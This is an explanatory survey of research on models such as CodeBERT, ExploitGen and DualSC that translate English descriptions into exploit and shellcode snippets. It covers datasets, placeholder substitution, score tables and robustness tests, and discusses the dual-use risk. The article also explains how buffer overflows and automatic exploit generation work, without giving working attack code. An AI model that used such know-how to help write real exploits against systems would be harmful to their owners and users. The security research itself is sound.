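# Generating exploit code from natural-language descriptions, and the risk of misuse

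## What is exploit code, and what does it mean to generate it from a description?

In exploit generation from natural language, a machine learning model turns an English description of attack code into the code itself. Research on this began in 2021, when researchers in Naples, Italy, and Charlotte, North Carolina, trained translation models on pairs of English sentences and lines of code from real exploits. Later systems relied mainly on CodeBERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of code and text. Much larger general-purpose models have since overtaken it. The research raises concerns about misuse because the same code can help both people who defend computers and people who break into them.

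### Vulnerabilities, exploits and shellcode

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it should not. Many arise because a program accepts input without checking it properly. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of twenty letters and then copies in whatever the user types. A name of two hundred letters spills into the neighbouring memory, which also holds a record of which instruction to carry out next. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who chooses the input carefully can overwrite that record and take control.

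An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit written to show that a vulnerability is real, usually to get it fixed. Shellcode is the small program that an exploit injects into the attacked software. It is named for its classic purpose of opening a shell, a command window from which the attacker can run anything else. An exploit of this kind needs both a way in through the flaw and shellcode to run once inside. The researchers of 2021 concentrated on the shellcode.

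Attackers write exploits to steal data, run malicious software or make a machine help flood a website with traffic. People working to improve security also write a good deal of exploit code. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, need exploits to find out whether a weakness is dangerous. Researchers publish proofs of concept to press vendors into releasing fixes and users into installing them. The overview article *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014) describes the field's purpose as finding security-critical bugs so that vendors can fix those bugs first. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011) point out in *AEG* that defenders can also feed exploits to software that uses them to create filters and block later attacks of the same type.

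In June 2021 the code-sharing site GitHub changed its rules to allow, and even encourage, proof-of-concept exploits, according to Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2022) in *Can We Generate Shellcodes via Natural Language?* Publishing these exploits can still do harm. The Errata Security blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) describes how angry people were when published proofs of concept led to attacks on their systems before they could patch them.

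Writing shellcode by hand takes unusual skill. Programmers mostly use assembly language, in which a line stands for one elementary operation of a particular type of processor. Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2021) explain in *EVIL* that assembly gives the writer full control of memory and of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots), which higher-level languages do not allow. The work is slow and error-prone. Shellcode for one operating system and processor will not run on another. Many vulnerabilities leave room for only a small amount of code, certain byte values may cut the input short, and antivirus software looks for known patterns. The finished exploit is also fragile. Avgerinos and colleagues found that starting a program from a different folder can change its memory layout, and that most proofs of concept in popular security advisories fail until somebody modifies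 them.

Skilled people typically needed weeks to write an exploit. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016 for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. According to Federal Times, in *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), they found that developing a fully functioning exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had found the flaw, and that undetected flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years. Three weeks is short compared with nearly seven years, so the work of writing exploits can never have held back a well-staffed attacker for long. It was a much higher barrier for people without the training, though even they could start from the thousands of exploits already in public databases, including shellcode going back to 2000.

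### Deriving an exploit from the program

Before 2021, researchers who wanted to automate this work mostly started from the target program. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, used the vendor's own repair as their guide. When a company fixes a flaw of the missing-check kind, the new version P′ contains a check that the old version P lacks, and an input that fails the new check probably does harm in the old version. Their system compared the two versions and listed the added checks. For each one it built a logical formula describing the inputs that would reach the check and fail it, then passed the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Finally the researchers tested the result on the old version. If φ is a rule that labels each run of a program safe or unsafe, the goal is an input x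 for which

φ(P(x)) = unsafe, but φ(P′(x)) = safe.

In the paper's running example, a program adds 2 to an even input or 3 to an odd one, then uses the sum as the amount of memory to reserve. A 32-bit number that passes its maximum, 2³² − 1, starts again from zero, so for the three largest possible inputs the program reserves almost no memory. The patched version checks that the sum is larger than the input. Only three of about 4.3 billion inputs fail that check, so random guessing would almost never find one, but a solver can work backwards from the check to find them.

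Brumley and colleagues produced exploits for five Microsoft programs this way, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. At the time, Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80% of the machines that checked for a patch, so someone who received a patch early could have attacked machines still waiting for it. Errata Security objected that "exploit" in the paper did not mean "working exploit", and that the method automated one step out of many. The objection is fair for three of the five programs, where the generated input at first only caused a crash and the researchers needed repeated attempts to gain control. It is less fair for the other two, where the generated inputs were already usable as attacks. One read files from protected folders on a web server, and the other froze an entire machine.

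AEG, the system that Avgerinos and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, did without the patch and found the flaw itself. It needed the program's source code as well as the runnable version. The system begins with symbolic execution, a technique that runs a program on unknowns instead of actual values and records which conditions the unknowns must meet to reach each point. When it comes to an unsafe operation, it runs the real program to learn how the memory is laid out, because source code alone does not settle whether an attacker can use a flaw. Copying 12 characters into a space for 10 is plainly a mistake, for example, yet a modern compiler would give both spaces 16 and nothing would spill over. A solver then looks for an input ε that satisfies

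Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true,

where Π_bug means that the input triggers the flaw and Π_exploit that it hands control to the attacker's code. As a last step AEG runs the program on that input and checks that the attack succeeds. Its output is thus a working exploit in the strict sense: an exploit that somebody has run, with success, against a vulnerable target.

AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, two of them for previously unreported flaws, in an average of 114.6 seconds each. Ten needed no hint from the user, but for the others a person had to supply part of the input, such as the @ sign in an email address. AEG handled only two kinds of flaw, and its designers did not address common defences such as the random shuffling of memory addresses. It chose its shellcode from about twenty ready-made pieces rather than writing its own.

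Heelan, in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, reviews similar work begun in 2009 and concludes that the approach works where protections are weak, as on cheap internet-connected devices, but was not a reasonable path to automatic exploitation in the real world. *A Systematic Literature Review on Automated Exploit* (2025) still ranks exploitation and repair as much harder than the other vulnerability tasks researchers have tried to automate.

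### Translating a description into code

*Shellcode_IA32* (Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the target program and treats writing shellcode as translation from English into assembly. The user types an intent, which is an English sentence describing what a piece of code should do, and the model returns a snippet, the line or few lines of code that correspond to it. In a harmless example from *EVIL*, the intent "add the value 4 to the eax register" is paired with the snippet `add eax, 4`. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model can translate sentences it was not trained on, though not always correctly.

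The model estimates p(a | e), the probability that snippet a is the right translation of intent e, and returns a snippet with a high probability. Unlike Π_bug and φ(P(x)), which state conditions on a particular program that a computer can test, p(a | e) involves only a sentence and a piece of code. A translation model of this kind cannot find a vulnerability or determine whether a given target has one, and it gets no feedback on whether its output works, so the user has to supply that knowledge. In return, the model writes code to the user's description, including shellcode, which AEG could only take from a prewritten set.

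In *EVIL*, Liguori and colleagues describe their approach as "radically different" from program analysis and complementary to it. The two do seem complementary, since program analysis is used to find the way in and translation helps write the code that runs afterwards. In their 2022 study, they are modest about everyday use and compare the model to a search engine. A programmer might consult the model for a snippet they have forgotten or do not yet feel confident writing, with the advantage that the answer fits the question.

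### The research groups and dual use

Two groups did most of the early work. Researchers at the University of Naples Federico II and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte wrote *Shellcode_IA32*, *EVIL* and the 2022 study. The other group formed around Nantong University in China. In *DualSC*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one model both to write shellcode from English and to explain existing shellcode in English. Yang and Chen then worked with colleagues at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and at Birkbeck, University of London, on *ExploitGen* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a system that builds on CodeBERT. Both Chinese-led projects used the Naples and Charlotte group's data, so their results do not independently confirm that group's findings on new material. *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information* (2024) also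 lists a system from other researchers, PT4Exploits, among its predecessors.

*EVIL* aims "to support both beginners and experienced researchers" by making exploits easier to create, and Yang and colleagues state the same aim in almost the same words in *ExploitGen*. To show the need, they collected questions about exploits and shellcode from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and found that only 45% had an answer that the questioner accepted. This figure means little without the rate for other programming topics, but it is plausible even without it that beginners find exploit code hard.

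This aim also raises the worry about misuse. A tool that makes it easier for a trainee penetration tester to learn to write exploits also makes it easier for a trainee criminal, since both can type the same sentence and get the same line of code. Knowledge or tools that serve both defence and attack are called dual-use. Yang and colleagues separate malicious exploit code, which steals data or runs malware, from benign exploit code, which helps to identify vulnerabilities so that someone can repair them. The distinction lies in how people use the code, since the text of the two may be identical.

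*DualSC* is a neat case. Its explaining half would help a defender who has captured an unfamiliar piece of shellcode and wants to know what it does. But Yang and colleagues trained both halves as a single network with shared parameters, so anyone who has the explainer has the generator as well. (The "dual" in the name refers to the two directions of translation and has nothing to do with dual use.)

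The papers use "encoder" and "decoder" in two unrelated senses. In a neural network, the encoder converts the input sentence into lists of numbers, and the decoder produces the output from those numbers, one piece at a time. For exploit writers, an encoder is a program, usually in Python, that disguises shellcode so that security software does not recognise it, and a decoder is an assembly program that restores the original on the attacked machine. *EVIL* trains neural networks of the encoder-decoder type to write both of these programs, and Liguori and colleagues add a footnote to distinguish the two senses. From here on, "encoder" and "decoder" refer only to the parts of a neural network, and the exploit writers' programs are called disguising and restoring programs.

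## How does a model such as CodeBERT turn an English sentence into code?

CodeBERT is an encoder with no decoder, so it cannot generate code on its own. Feng, Guo and colleagues introduced it in *CodeBERT* (2020) as a general-purpose model for tasks that involve both English and code, such as finding a function from an English query. To make it translate English into exploit code, researchers had to add a decoder and train the two together on pairs of English descriptions and code snippets.

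### Pretraining on code and text

Feng and colleagues trained CodeBERT on functions (self-contained blocks of code) in six programming languages: Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. About 2.1 million of the functions had an English description, and another 6.4 million had none.

Before any text reaches the network, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words. "Lower", for instance, may become "low" and "er". Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The network adds a further vector for the token's position, because otherwise it could not tell "move eax to ebx" from "move ebx to eax". Twelve layers revise these vectors one after another. The central step in each layer is self-attention, in which every token's vector takes in information from all the others:

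Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three versions of the token vectors, which the network computes with parameters learned in training. QKᵀ gives a score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key vector, stops the scores from growing too large, and softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's new vector is the weighted average of the V vectors. In "add the value 4 to the eax register", "register" might have a large weight in the new vector for "eax".

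CodeBERT's weights started out as those of RoBERTa, a model already trained on English text, and pretraining on code adjusted them by means of two tasks. In masked language modelling, the training program hides some tokens in a function and its description, and the network predicts them from what remains. It minimises

L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | masked description, masked code),

where the sum runs over the hidden positions and xᵢ is the token that stood at position i. The loss is zero if the network gives every hidden token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Suppose the description is "return the larger of a and b" and the hidden token is `max` in `max(a, b)`. The code alone would allow many functions there, but the word "larger" narrows the choice to one. To do well across millions of such cases, the network has to connect English words with the code that usually goes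 with them.

The other task is replaced token detection. Small helper models fill the hidden positions with plausible tokens, some of them wrong, and CodeBERT labels every token in the result as original or replaced. If a helper restores the right token, that token counts as original. This task does not need an English description, so Feng and colleagues could also use the 6.4 million functions that lacked one.

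Neither of CodeBERT's pretraining tasks involves writing a sequence from beginning to end. The pretraining data also doesn't include assembly, the language of most shellcode, and assembly is an odd fit for a model trained on Python and Java. It has registers, memory addresses and labels where those languages have variables, and a single line of Python may correspond to several instructions. In their 2022 study, Liguori and colleagues say they used CodeBERT anyway because there is too little public assembly code to pretrain a model from scratch, and because an existing model let them reuse pretraining that would have been expensive to repeat.

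### Writing the snippet one token at a time

The Naples and Charlotte group attached a six-layer decoder to CodeBERT's twelve-layer encoder. The encoder started from its pretrained weights, while the decoder had no pretraining. The group then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a small dataset for one task. The assembly data in *EVIL* has 3,715 pairs, about one for every 565 functions with descriptions in CodeBERT's pretraining data. The Python data has 15,540 pairs, but only 1,114 came from exploits. The other 14,426 came from an ordinary web framework. Liguori and colleagues added the web code so that the model could mix everyday Python with the low-level byte operations that exploits need.

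Models of this generation need fine-tuning. In *The Power of Words*, Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024) tested three other pretrained code models on PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows. Without fine-tuning, the models often produced Python instead.

The fine-tuned model could not possibly store p(a | e), the probability of snippet a given intent e, for every possible snippet, so its decoder works one token at a time:

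p(a | e) = ∏ p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, e), for t = 1 to T

T is the number of tokens in the snippet, aₜ is the token at position t, and a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. The sign ∏ means the T probabilities are multiplied together. The probability of any sequence equals this product exactly, so the decoder only has to estimate which token comes next, given the sentence and the tokens it has already written.

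Take the intent "add the value 4 to the eax register", which has eight tokens. The correct snippet, `add eax, 4`, has four, because the comma counts as one. With invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

| Step | Already written | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | `add` | 0.90 |
| 2 | `add` | `eax` | 0.80 |
| 3 | `add eax` | `,` | 0.99 |
| 4 | `add eax,` | `4` | 0.95 |

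The product is about 0.68. The 4 comes before "eax" in the English sentence but after it in the code, so a word-by-word replacement would fail. The decoder has its own attention step over all of the encoder's vectors, so it can output "eax" first and the 4 afterwards. During fine-tuning, the training program compares each prediction with the reference snippet and adjusts the weights to reduce − Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, e), the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

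A decoder that always picks the most probable next token can miss the most probable snippet. Suppose `mov` (the instruction for copying a value) has a probability of 0.50 at the first step and `add` has 0.45, but the best way to finish the snippet has a probability of only 0.30 after `mov`, against 0.75 after `add`. The full snippet starting with `add` is then more than twice as likely, at 0.34 against 0.15. Checking every possible snippet would take far too long. Yang and colleagues describe the usual compromise, beam search, which keeps several of the best partial snippets at each step and drops the rest. It usually finds a good snippet, but it isn't guaranteed to find the most probable one.

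### Placeholder substitution

Exploit code is full of names and numbers that rarely appear in a network's training data, such as a label that one programmer made up or a value that occurs in a single program. In the dataset for the 2022 study, words that appear only once or twice account for 7.3% of the assembly. This share matters because one wrong token is enough to break a snippet.

The researchers' answer is to keep these tokens away from the network. A separate program, called an Intent Parser in *EVIL* and a Template Parser in *ExploitGen*, finds the names and values in the intent, swaps them for neutral placeholders and records the swaps. After translation, another program puts the originals back. For the harmless example, the steps look like this:

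| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Intent | add the value 4 to the eax register |
| Intent with placeholders | add the value var0 to the var1 register |
| Record | var0 = 4, var1 = eax |
| Output of the network | `add var1, var0` |
| Restored snippet | `add eax, 4` |

The real systems also drop filler words such as "the". The numbering follows the English word order, so the network still has to learn that var1 comes first in the assembly, but it no longer has to learn this separately for each register and number. After the same substitution in the training data, "add the value 9 to the ebx register" gives exactly the same pair as the sentence about 4 and eax, so many rare examples become one common pattern.

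The method fails when the parser misreads the sentence or the network produces a placeholder with no entry in the record. In one case from the 2022 study, the parser missed the register named in the intent and picked out a different one. The output contained "var3", which stayed in the code because it corresponded to nothing in the sentence. Yang and colleagues found a similar stray "var3" in a case where the record held only var0 and var1. Their parser also handled numerals but not number words, so an intent about the "second element" of a list led to code with the wrong index. In *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information*, the intent "Negate the result" contains no register name, and the model's output was `not var`, with a bare placeholder where the register should be.

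### What the placeholders contribute

Researchers can measure how much a component matters by removing it and running the test again. The papers mostly report two scores. Exact match is the share of generated snippets that are identical to the reference code. BLEU-4 measures how many sequences of one to four tokens the output shares with the reference, so a snippet with one mistake can still get partial credit.

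Liguori and colleagues ran this test in *EVIL*. On assembly, placeholder substitution raised CodeBERT's BLEU-4 from 22.72 to 82.99, but exact match was 45.9% both with and without it. That is 140 of the 305 test snippets, though not necessarily the same 140. The placeholders must have brought the faulty snippets much closer to the reference without increasing the number of exact matches. On Python, BLEU-4 rose from 65.76 to 83.50 and exact match from 48% to 56%.

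In the 2022 study, substitution raised CodeBERT's exact match for assembly from 67.39% to 89.75%, whereas the result in *EVIL* was flat. *EVIL* tested assembly on 20 programs that restore disguised shellcode, while the 2022 study used 30 complete shellcodes of many kinds. *EVIL* alone is therefore not enough to conclude that placeholders improve only partial credit.

Both studies also tested Seq2Seq, an older type of network with no pretraining. The table shows exact match in per cent.

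| Test | Seq2Seq without placeholders | CodeBERT without placeholders | Seq2Seq with placeholders | CodeBERT with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EVIL*, Python | 31.2 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| *EVIL*, assembly | 25.3 | 45.9 | 41.0 | 45.9 |
| 2022 study, assembly | 51.6 | 67.4 | 82.9 | 89.8 |

CodeBERT's lead over the older network shrinks in every row when placeholders are used. It falls from about 21 percentage points to 5 on the *EVIL* assembly test, and from 16 to 7 in the 2022 study. A good part of that lead thus seems to have come from CodeBERT's better handling of unfamiliar names and values, and a simple lookup can do much of that handling.

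### What pretraining contributes

CodeBERT differs from Seq2Seq in both design and pretraining, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. In *ExploitGen*, Yang and colleagues provide a better comparison by also training a Transformer, the same type of network as CodeBERT, from scratch. Both models used placeholders. On Python, exact match was 41.07% for the Transformer trained from scratch and 59.47% for CodeBERT. On assembly, it was 38.36% and 51.80%. Pretraining therefore helped with both languages, but it helped more with Python, which was in CodeBERT's pretraining data, than with assembly, which was not.

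DualSC, the earlier system that writes and explains shellcode, almost matched CodeBERT without pretraining, scoring 50.49% on the same assembly test. It uses a smaller network suited to small datasets and a set of rules that repair its output.

Knowledge of English may matter as much as knowledge of code. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of CodeGPT, a decoder-only model. The first had learned only from code and its descriptions, while the second had started from GPT-2, a general language model. On assembly, the first scored 48.52% for exact match and the second 61.31%. The second also scored well ahead of CodeBERT, but knowledge of English cannot fully explain that lead, because CodeBERT had started from an English model too.

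CodeBERT's decoder starts with no pretraining, and the evidence is mixed on whether models with a pretrained decoder do better. *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information* compared six models on English descriptions with details missing. CodeT5+, whose encoder and decoder were both pretrained, scored 59.35% on exact match, against 45.99% for CodeBERT. But PLBart, whose encoder and decoder were also pretrained, scored only 7.44%.

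### Two readings of the same sentence

Placeholders discard information. Renaming a Python variable from `total` to `var0` makes little difference, but register names in assembly have fixed meanings. For instance, `al` is the lowest byte of `eax`, and a network that receives only `var0` cannot use that fact. The parser also sometimes replaces the wrong word, and the network then has no access to the original.

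ExploitGen therefore processes each intent twice. One CodeBERT encoder receives the raw sentence and another receives the version with placeholders. The system combines their outputs and passes the result to a single decoder, which writes a snippet with placeholders for the lookup to fill in. If R stands for the vectors from the raw sentence and P for those from the placeholder version, the decoder receives

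C = R + G(R, P),

where G is a small network that works on the two sets of vectors, their difference and their product. Because the formula adds R back in at the end, the raw sentence still gets through when the parser has made a mess of the other version.

Yang and colleagues tested four arrangements of input and output. These are the exact-match scores in per cent:

| Input | Output | Python | Assembly |
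|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 56.27 | 53.11 |
| Placeholders | Placeholders | 61.60 | 54.09 |
| Raw | Placeholders | 62.40 | 62.95 |
| Both | Placeholders | 70.93 | 66.89 |

The second row uses the same arrangement as *EVIL* and shows the same pattern on assembly. Placeholders on both sides add about 11 points of BLEU-4 but only 1 point of exact match. The flat score in *EVIL* was therefore probably not due to chance, at least for this set of test programs. The third row suggests a reason, since exact match on assembly rises by almost 10 points when the network receives the real names but writes placeholders. For Python, it hardly matters whether the input has real names or placeholders, as one would expect if register names carry meaning and variable names mostly do not.

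The network therefore learned mainly how to choose an instruction and put its parts in the right order. It was much less reliable at reproducing a particular name or number, and it scored better when an ordinary program handled that task. The headline figures for these systems measure the network and that program together, so they would overstate what the network can do alone, especially on assembly.

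The second encoder improved exact match only when the fusion network G combined its output with the first encoder's. When Yang and colleagues added the two sets of vectors together instead, exact match was 61.75% on Python and 60.52% on assembly, slightly below the score for raw input alone. With G, the scores rose to 69.07% and 66.23%. They did not test a single encoder of twice the size, so some of the gain over one encoder could come from the extra capacity.

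ExploitGen also has a component that uses all twelve layers of each encoder instead of only the last. Earlier research had suggested that the first layers of such networks mostly capture surface features of the text, the middle layers grammar and the last layers meaning. The component computes a weight for each layer and passes on the weighted sum. In one Python example, the encoder for the raw sentence put most weight on its final layer, while the encoder for the placeholder version spread its weight over the last three. Adding this component to the fusion network improved exact match only slightly, by 1.86 points on Python (about seven of 375 snippets) and 0.66 points on assembly (about two of 305).

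### Extra pretraining on single lines

CodeBERT is pretrained on whole functions paired with descriptions, whereas an intent usually describes one line. To narrow this gap, Yang and colleagues continued the masked-token training, first on C++ programs from a programming contest site, with an English description for each line, and then on the exploit data. They also trained the two encoders separately before joining them.

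The extra pretraining alone raised exact match from 66.93% to 67.47% on Python and from 60.98% to 62.00% on assembly, a gain of two or three snippets on each. Training the encoders separately, without the extra pretraining, raised it to 68.80% and 64.34%. The full system, which does both, reached 70.93% and 66.89%.

Gains of a point or two are hard to distinguish from chance in tests this small. Plain CodeBERT with placeholders scored 45.9% on assembly in *EVIL* and 51.80% when Yang and colleagues ran it on the same data, so setting up the same model again can shift the result by about six points. The effects of placeholder output and fusion are larger, which makes them easier to distinguish from this variation than the effect of extra pretraining. In the PowerShell study, Liguori and colleagues gave three models additional pretraining on nearly 90,000 samples of general PowerShell code.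 This generally helped CodeT5+ and CodeGPT, most of all when fine-tuning was brief, but did not consistently help CodeGen.

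## How much must the user already know?

To get working code from these models, users had to know almost everything about the program except how to write it in code. Most of the English sentences in the training data describe a single line of code, so users have to describe the program to a fine-tuned model one line at a time.

### What the training pairs contain

The first dataset, Shellcode_IA32, has 3,200 pairs. Liguori and colleagues took about 90% of the code from real shellcodes for Linux on 32-bit Intel processors, which programmers had published in two public databases between 2000 and 2020. The other 10% came from assembly textbooks and tutorials. Where the original programmer had left a comment on the code, the researchers used it as the intent. Otherwise they wrote the intent themselves, in the style of the textbooks.

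This manual work kept the dataset small. The group searched GitHub for more assembly code but found little, and most assembly code has nothing to do with exploits. CoNaLa, a dataset of English and ordinary Python, has fewer than 3,000 hand-annotated pairs, but it also has almost 600,000 collected automatically from Stack Overflow, and shellcode has no comparable source.

For *EVIL*, the group enlarged the assembly set with code from programs that restore disguised shellcode. The Python set is even larger, but most of it is the web framework code.

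| Dataset | Pairs | Share with several lines of code | Average intent, in tokens | Average snippet, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellcode_IA32 | 3,200 | 16% | 9 | 4 |
| *EVIL*, assembly | 3,715 | 21% | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| *EVIL*, Python | 15,540 | not given | 14.9 | 11.9 |

In both assembly datasets, the average description is about twice as long as the code. In their 2022 study, Liguori and colleagues concede that some descriptions are too literal and cumbersome. For example, "Push the contents of eax onto the stack" (the stack is an area of memory for temporary values) takes longer to type than the instruction, `push eax`. They reply that other datasets have the same problem. CoNaLa, for instance, has "assign float 9.8 to variable GRAVITY" for `GRAVITY = 9.8`. They also argue that wordy descriptions give the model more to learn from. That is a fair defence of the training data, but users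 would have to write sentences like these themselves.

The multi-line pairs come closer to what a user might want. In *EVIL*, about a fifth of the assembly intents produce between two and five instructions. Many of these intents are long sentences that spell out every step. One is a request to compare two named registers, then jump to one named place in the program if they differ and another if they match. A few are more abstract. One is only a request to put the name of the shell program into a register, which takes three instructions that the sentence doesn't mention. Other snippets clear a register without producing the zero bytes that can cut an input short. In cases like these, the model also supplies a little of the exploit writer's skill.

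### The user designs the program

Before describing the program, the user has to decide what it should do, in what order, which register will hold each value and where the program should jump. Shellcode also has to request services from the operating system by number. One intent in the Shellcode_IA32 paper gives both the number and the register to put it in, and someone who doesn't know the number cannot write that sentence. The model then chooses the instruction, puts its parts in the right order and adds the punctuation.

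The user does not have to supply much notation. Shellcode_IA32 contains 52 distinct instructions, and two of them, one for copying a value and one for pushing a value onto the stack, make up about half of the code. Designing the program is probably harder to learn. The 30 complete shellcodes in the 2022 test average 27 lines and range from 12 to 61. Even if some sentences each described several lines, a user would need to write roughly twenty, in the right order, for a program of average length.

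The researchers who wrote the intents also had the finished code in front of them, so they could describe each instruction exactly, whereas a user has to describe instructions that don't exist yet. High scores on such sentences are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would serve someone with only a vague idea of the program.

Liguori and colleagues also recommend the model in *EVIL* as something like a search engine for snippets, which need not be perfect to be useful. Most of the snippets that did the wrong thing had a wrong label or variable name or lacked parentheses, and a programmer could fix them with a single edit. This argument is convincing for users who can read assembly, but much less so for the beginners *EVIL* also aims to support, who may not notice the mistake or may not know what to look up.

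Neither study tested the tool with users. In the 2022 study, Liguori and colleagues leave for future work an evaluation in which people write their own intents. They also say their ultimate goal, not yet achieved, is to generate whole shellcodes from short intents.

Some later work kept the same format. In 2024, Liguori and colleagues paired 1,127 PowerShell commands with descriptions about as long as the commands, and the system in *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (2026) learns from an extended version of such a set. Other researchers have moved away from this format. *MalGEN* (2025) gave eight code models 120 descriptions, each of an attack's overall behaviour across several stages. Some newer models can start from a description of the vulnerability.

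### Knowledge that the sentence leaves out

Experts tend to leave details unstated, and the early models inferred them inconsistently. One intent in *EVIL* was to clear the `ecx` register and then move 25 into "the lower 8 bits of the register". An assembly programmer knows that these bits are called `cl`, but the model generated `al`, the lowest part of a different register. In the Shellcode_IA32 paper, the intent "Perform a bit-wise inversion of edx" should have produced `not edx`, which flips every bit, but the model generated `and edx, 0`, which sets every bit to zero.

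Sometimes the model correctly supplied a missing detail. Another intent in *EVIL* referred only to "the current byte of the shellcode", and the model used the register that programmers usually use to point to it. The model had evidently learned some conventions from the examples, but a user could not count on it to follow any particular one.

### Rewording the descriptions

In *Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation* (2023), Improta, Liguori and colleagues measured how much the models depended on the wording of the training data. They extended Shellcode_IA32 to 5,900 pairs and fine-tuned Seq2Seq, which had no pretraining, and two pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+. Then they altered the 590 intents in the test set in two ways.

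In word substitution, a program replaced about a tenth of the words in each intent, and at least one, with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech. "Store the shellcode pointer in the ESI register" became "Save the shellcode pointer in the ESI register". Without the restrictions on meaning and grammar, "store" turned into "stock". The program did not change technical terms. To identify them, the researchers compared the dataset with an 832-page book about the English language and protected any word that was at least 50 times as frequent in the dataset as in the book, or that did not occur in the book.

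In word omission, the program removed only one group of words from a description: all the verbs, all the words for parts of a program (such as "register"), or all the names (such as "eax"). Each group made up about 13% or 14% of the words on average.

The test would mean little if the changes altered what the descriptions said, so Improta and colleagues used only altered descriptions that a language model scored above 0.80 for similarity in meaning to the original. They also had 31 people with a background in software security rate a sample of 1,104 descriptions from 1 to 5. About 85% of the altered descriptions above the threshold received a 3 or higher.

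The survey is good evidence that the altered descriptions fit the code, but not that anyone could have written the code from them. A rating of 3 meant only "some confidence" that the description still matched the code. The raters also saw the code and the original description next to the altered one, so they could easily fill in a missing register name.

Three assembly experts then checked by hand whether each generated snippet did what the intent described. The table gives the percentage that did. "Original training" means the model was trained only on unaltered intents, and "altered training" means it was trained only on intents with the same kind of change as in the test.

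| Model | Unaltered test | Words substituted, original training | Words substituted, altered training | Words omitted, original training | Words omitted, altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 65 | 51 | 57 | 33 | 40 |
| CodeBERT | 69 | 49 | 64 | 32 | 48 |
| CodeT5+ | 69 | 42 | 67 | 37 | 47 |

Substituting a few synonyms lowered CodeBERT's score by 20 percentage points and CodeT5+'s by 27. Seq2Seq's score fell by only 14, so pretraining on large amounts of English and code did not protect the other two. In one crude error, replacing "subtract" with "deducting" in an intent about two registers changed the output from a subtraction to an `or`, a logical operation. Omission did more damage, roughly halving every model's score. Of the snippets CodeBERT translated correctly from the original intents, 68% were still correct after substitution and 44% after omission.

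Training on altered intents recovered most of the performance lost to synonyms. CodeT5+ regained 25 of the 27 points it had lost, and CodeBERT 15 of 20. When words were omitted, CodeT5+ regained only 10 of 32 points and CodeBERT 16 of 37. Improta and colleagues replaced the original training intents instead of adding to them, so the improvement came from more varied wording, not a larger dataset.

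The difference makes sense, because a model can learn from examples that "deduct" means "subtract", but training can't teach it which register the user had in mind if the sentence doesn't say. A human expert with only that sentence would have to guess too. It would therefore be unfair to blame the models for the whole drop in scores when words are omitted. However, a sentence missing its verb or the word "register" often still contains enough information to work out the meaning, and the published scores combine all three kinds of omission.

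Varied training sometimes helped with ordinary intents too. When half the training intents were altered, CodeT5+ scored 3.1 points higher on the unaltered test with substitution and 4.0 points higher with omission, although omission lowered the other two models' scores by up to about 2 points. One intent in this test was to "move the bits of ax to the right". With the original training, a model produced `mov`, apparently because "move" nearly always meant copying in its examples. With varied training, it produced the correct instruction for shifting bits.

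The study also suggests that the models make more errors when one sentence has to produce more code. Before any alteration, the three models were right on about 71% of single-line snippets on average, but only about 56% of multi-line ones. The 2022 study found no such gap, with CodeBERT right on 93.1% of single-line snippets and 93.8% of multi-line ones. But those percentages imply that only 48 snippets were multi-line, so the larger and later test is the better guide.

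### Letting the model see earlier lines

People often leave out a detail because they have just mentioned it. "Move 22 into the lower byte" is unclear alone, but after "Clear the eax register" it means `mov al, 22`. The earlier example "Negate the result", which left models of CodeBERT's generation with only a placeholder, also followed a sentence that named the register. A tool that gives the model the earlier sentences might therefore let the user write more naturally.

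*Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information* tested this idea on six models in 2024. The researchers took 2,167 pairs of descriptions and code from 20 real shellcodes and the multi-line part of Shellcode_IA32, and made some of the descriptions less precise. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on vague descriptions alone, on descriptions joined to one or two relevant earlier ones, and on descriptions joined to one or two irrelevant ones. The scores are exact-match percentages.

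| Model | Details missing | One relevant intent | Two relevant intents | One irrelevant intent | Two irrelevant intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 45.99 | 61.07 | 47.90 | 30.15 | 35.69 |
| CodeT5+ | 59.35 | 62.40 | 62.79 | 45.42 | 47.33 |
| PLBart | 7.44 | 13.55 | 10.31 | 16.98 | 7.25 |
| CodeGen | 30.92 | 43.70 | 36.26 | 61.83 | 50.76 |
| CodeGPT | 16.60 | 25.38 | 22.14 | 46.76 | 37.02 |
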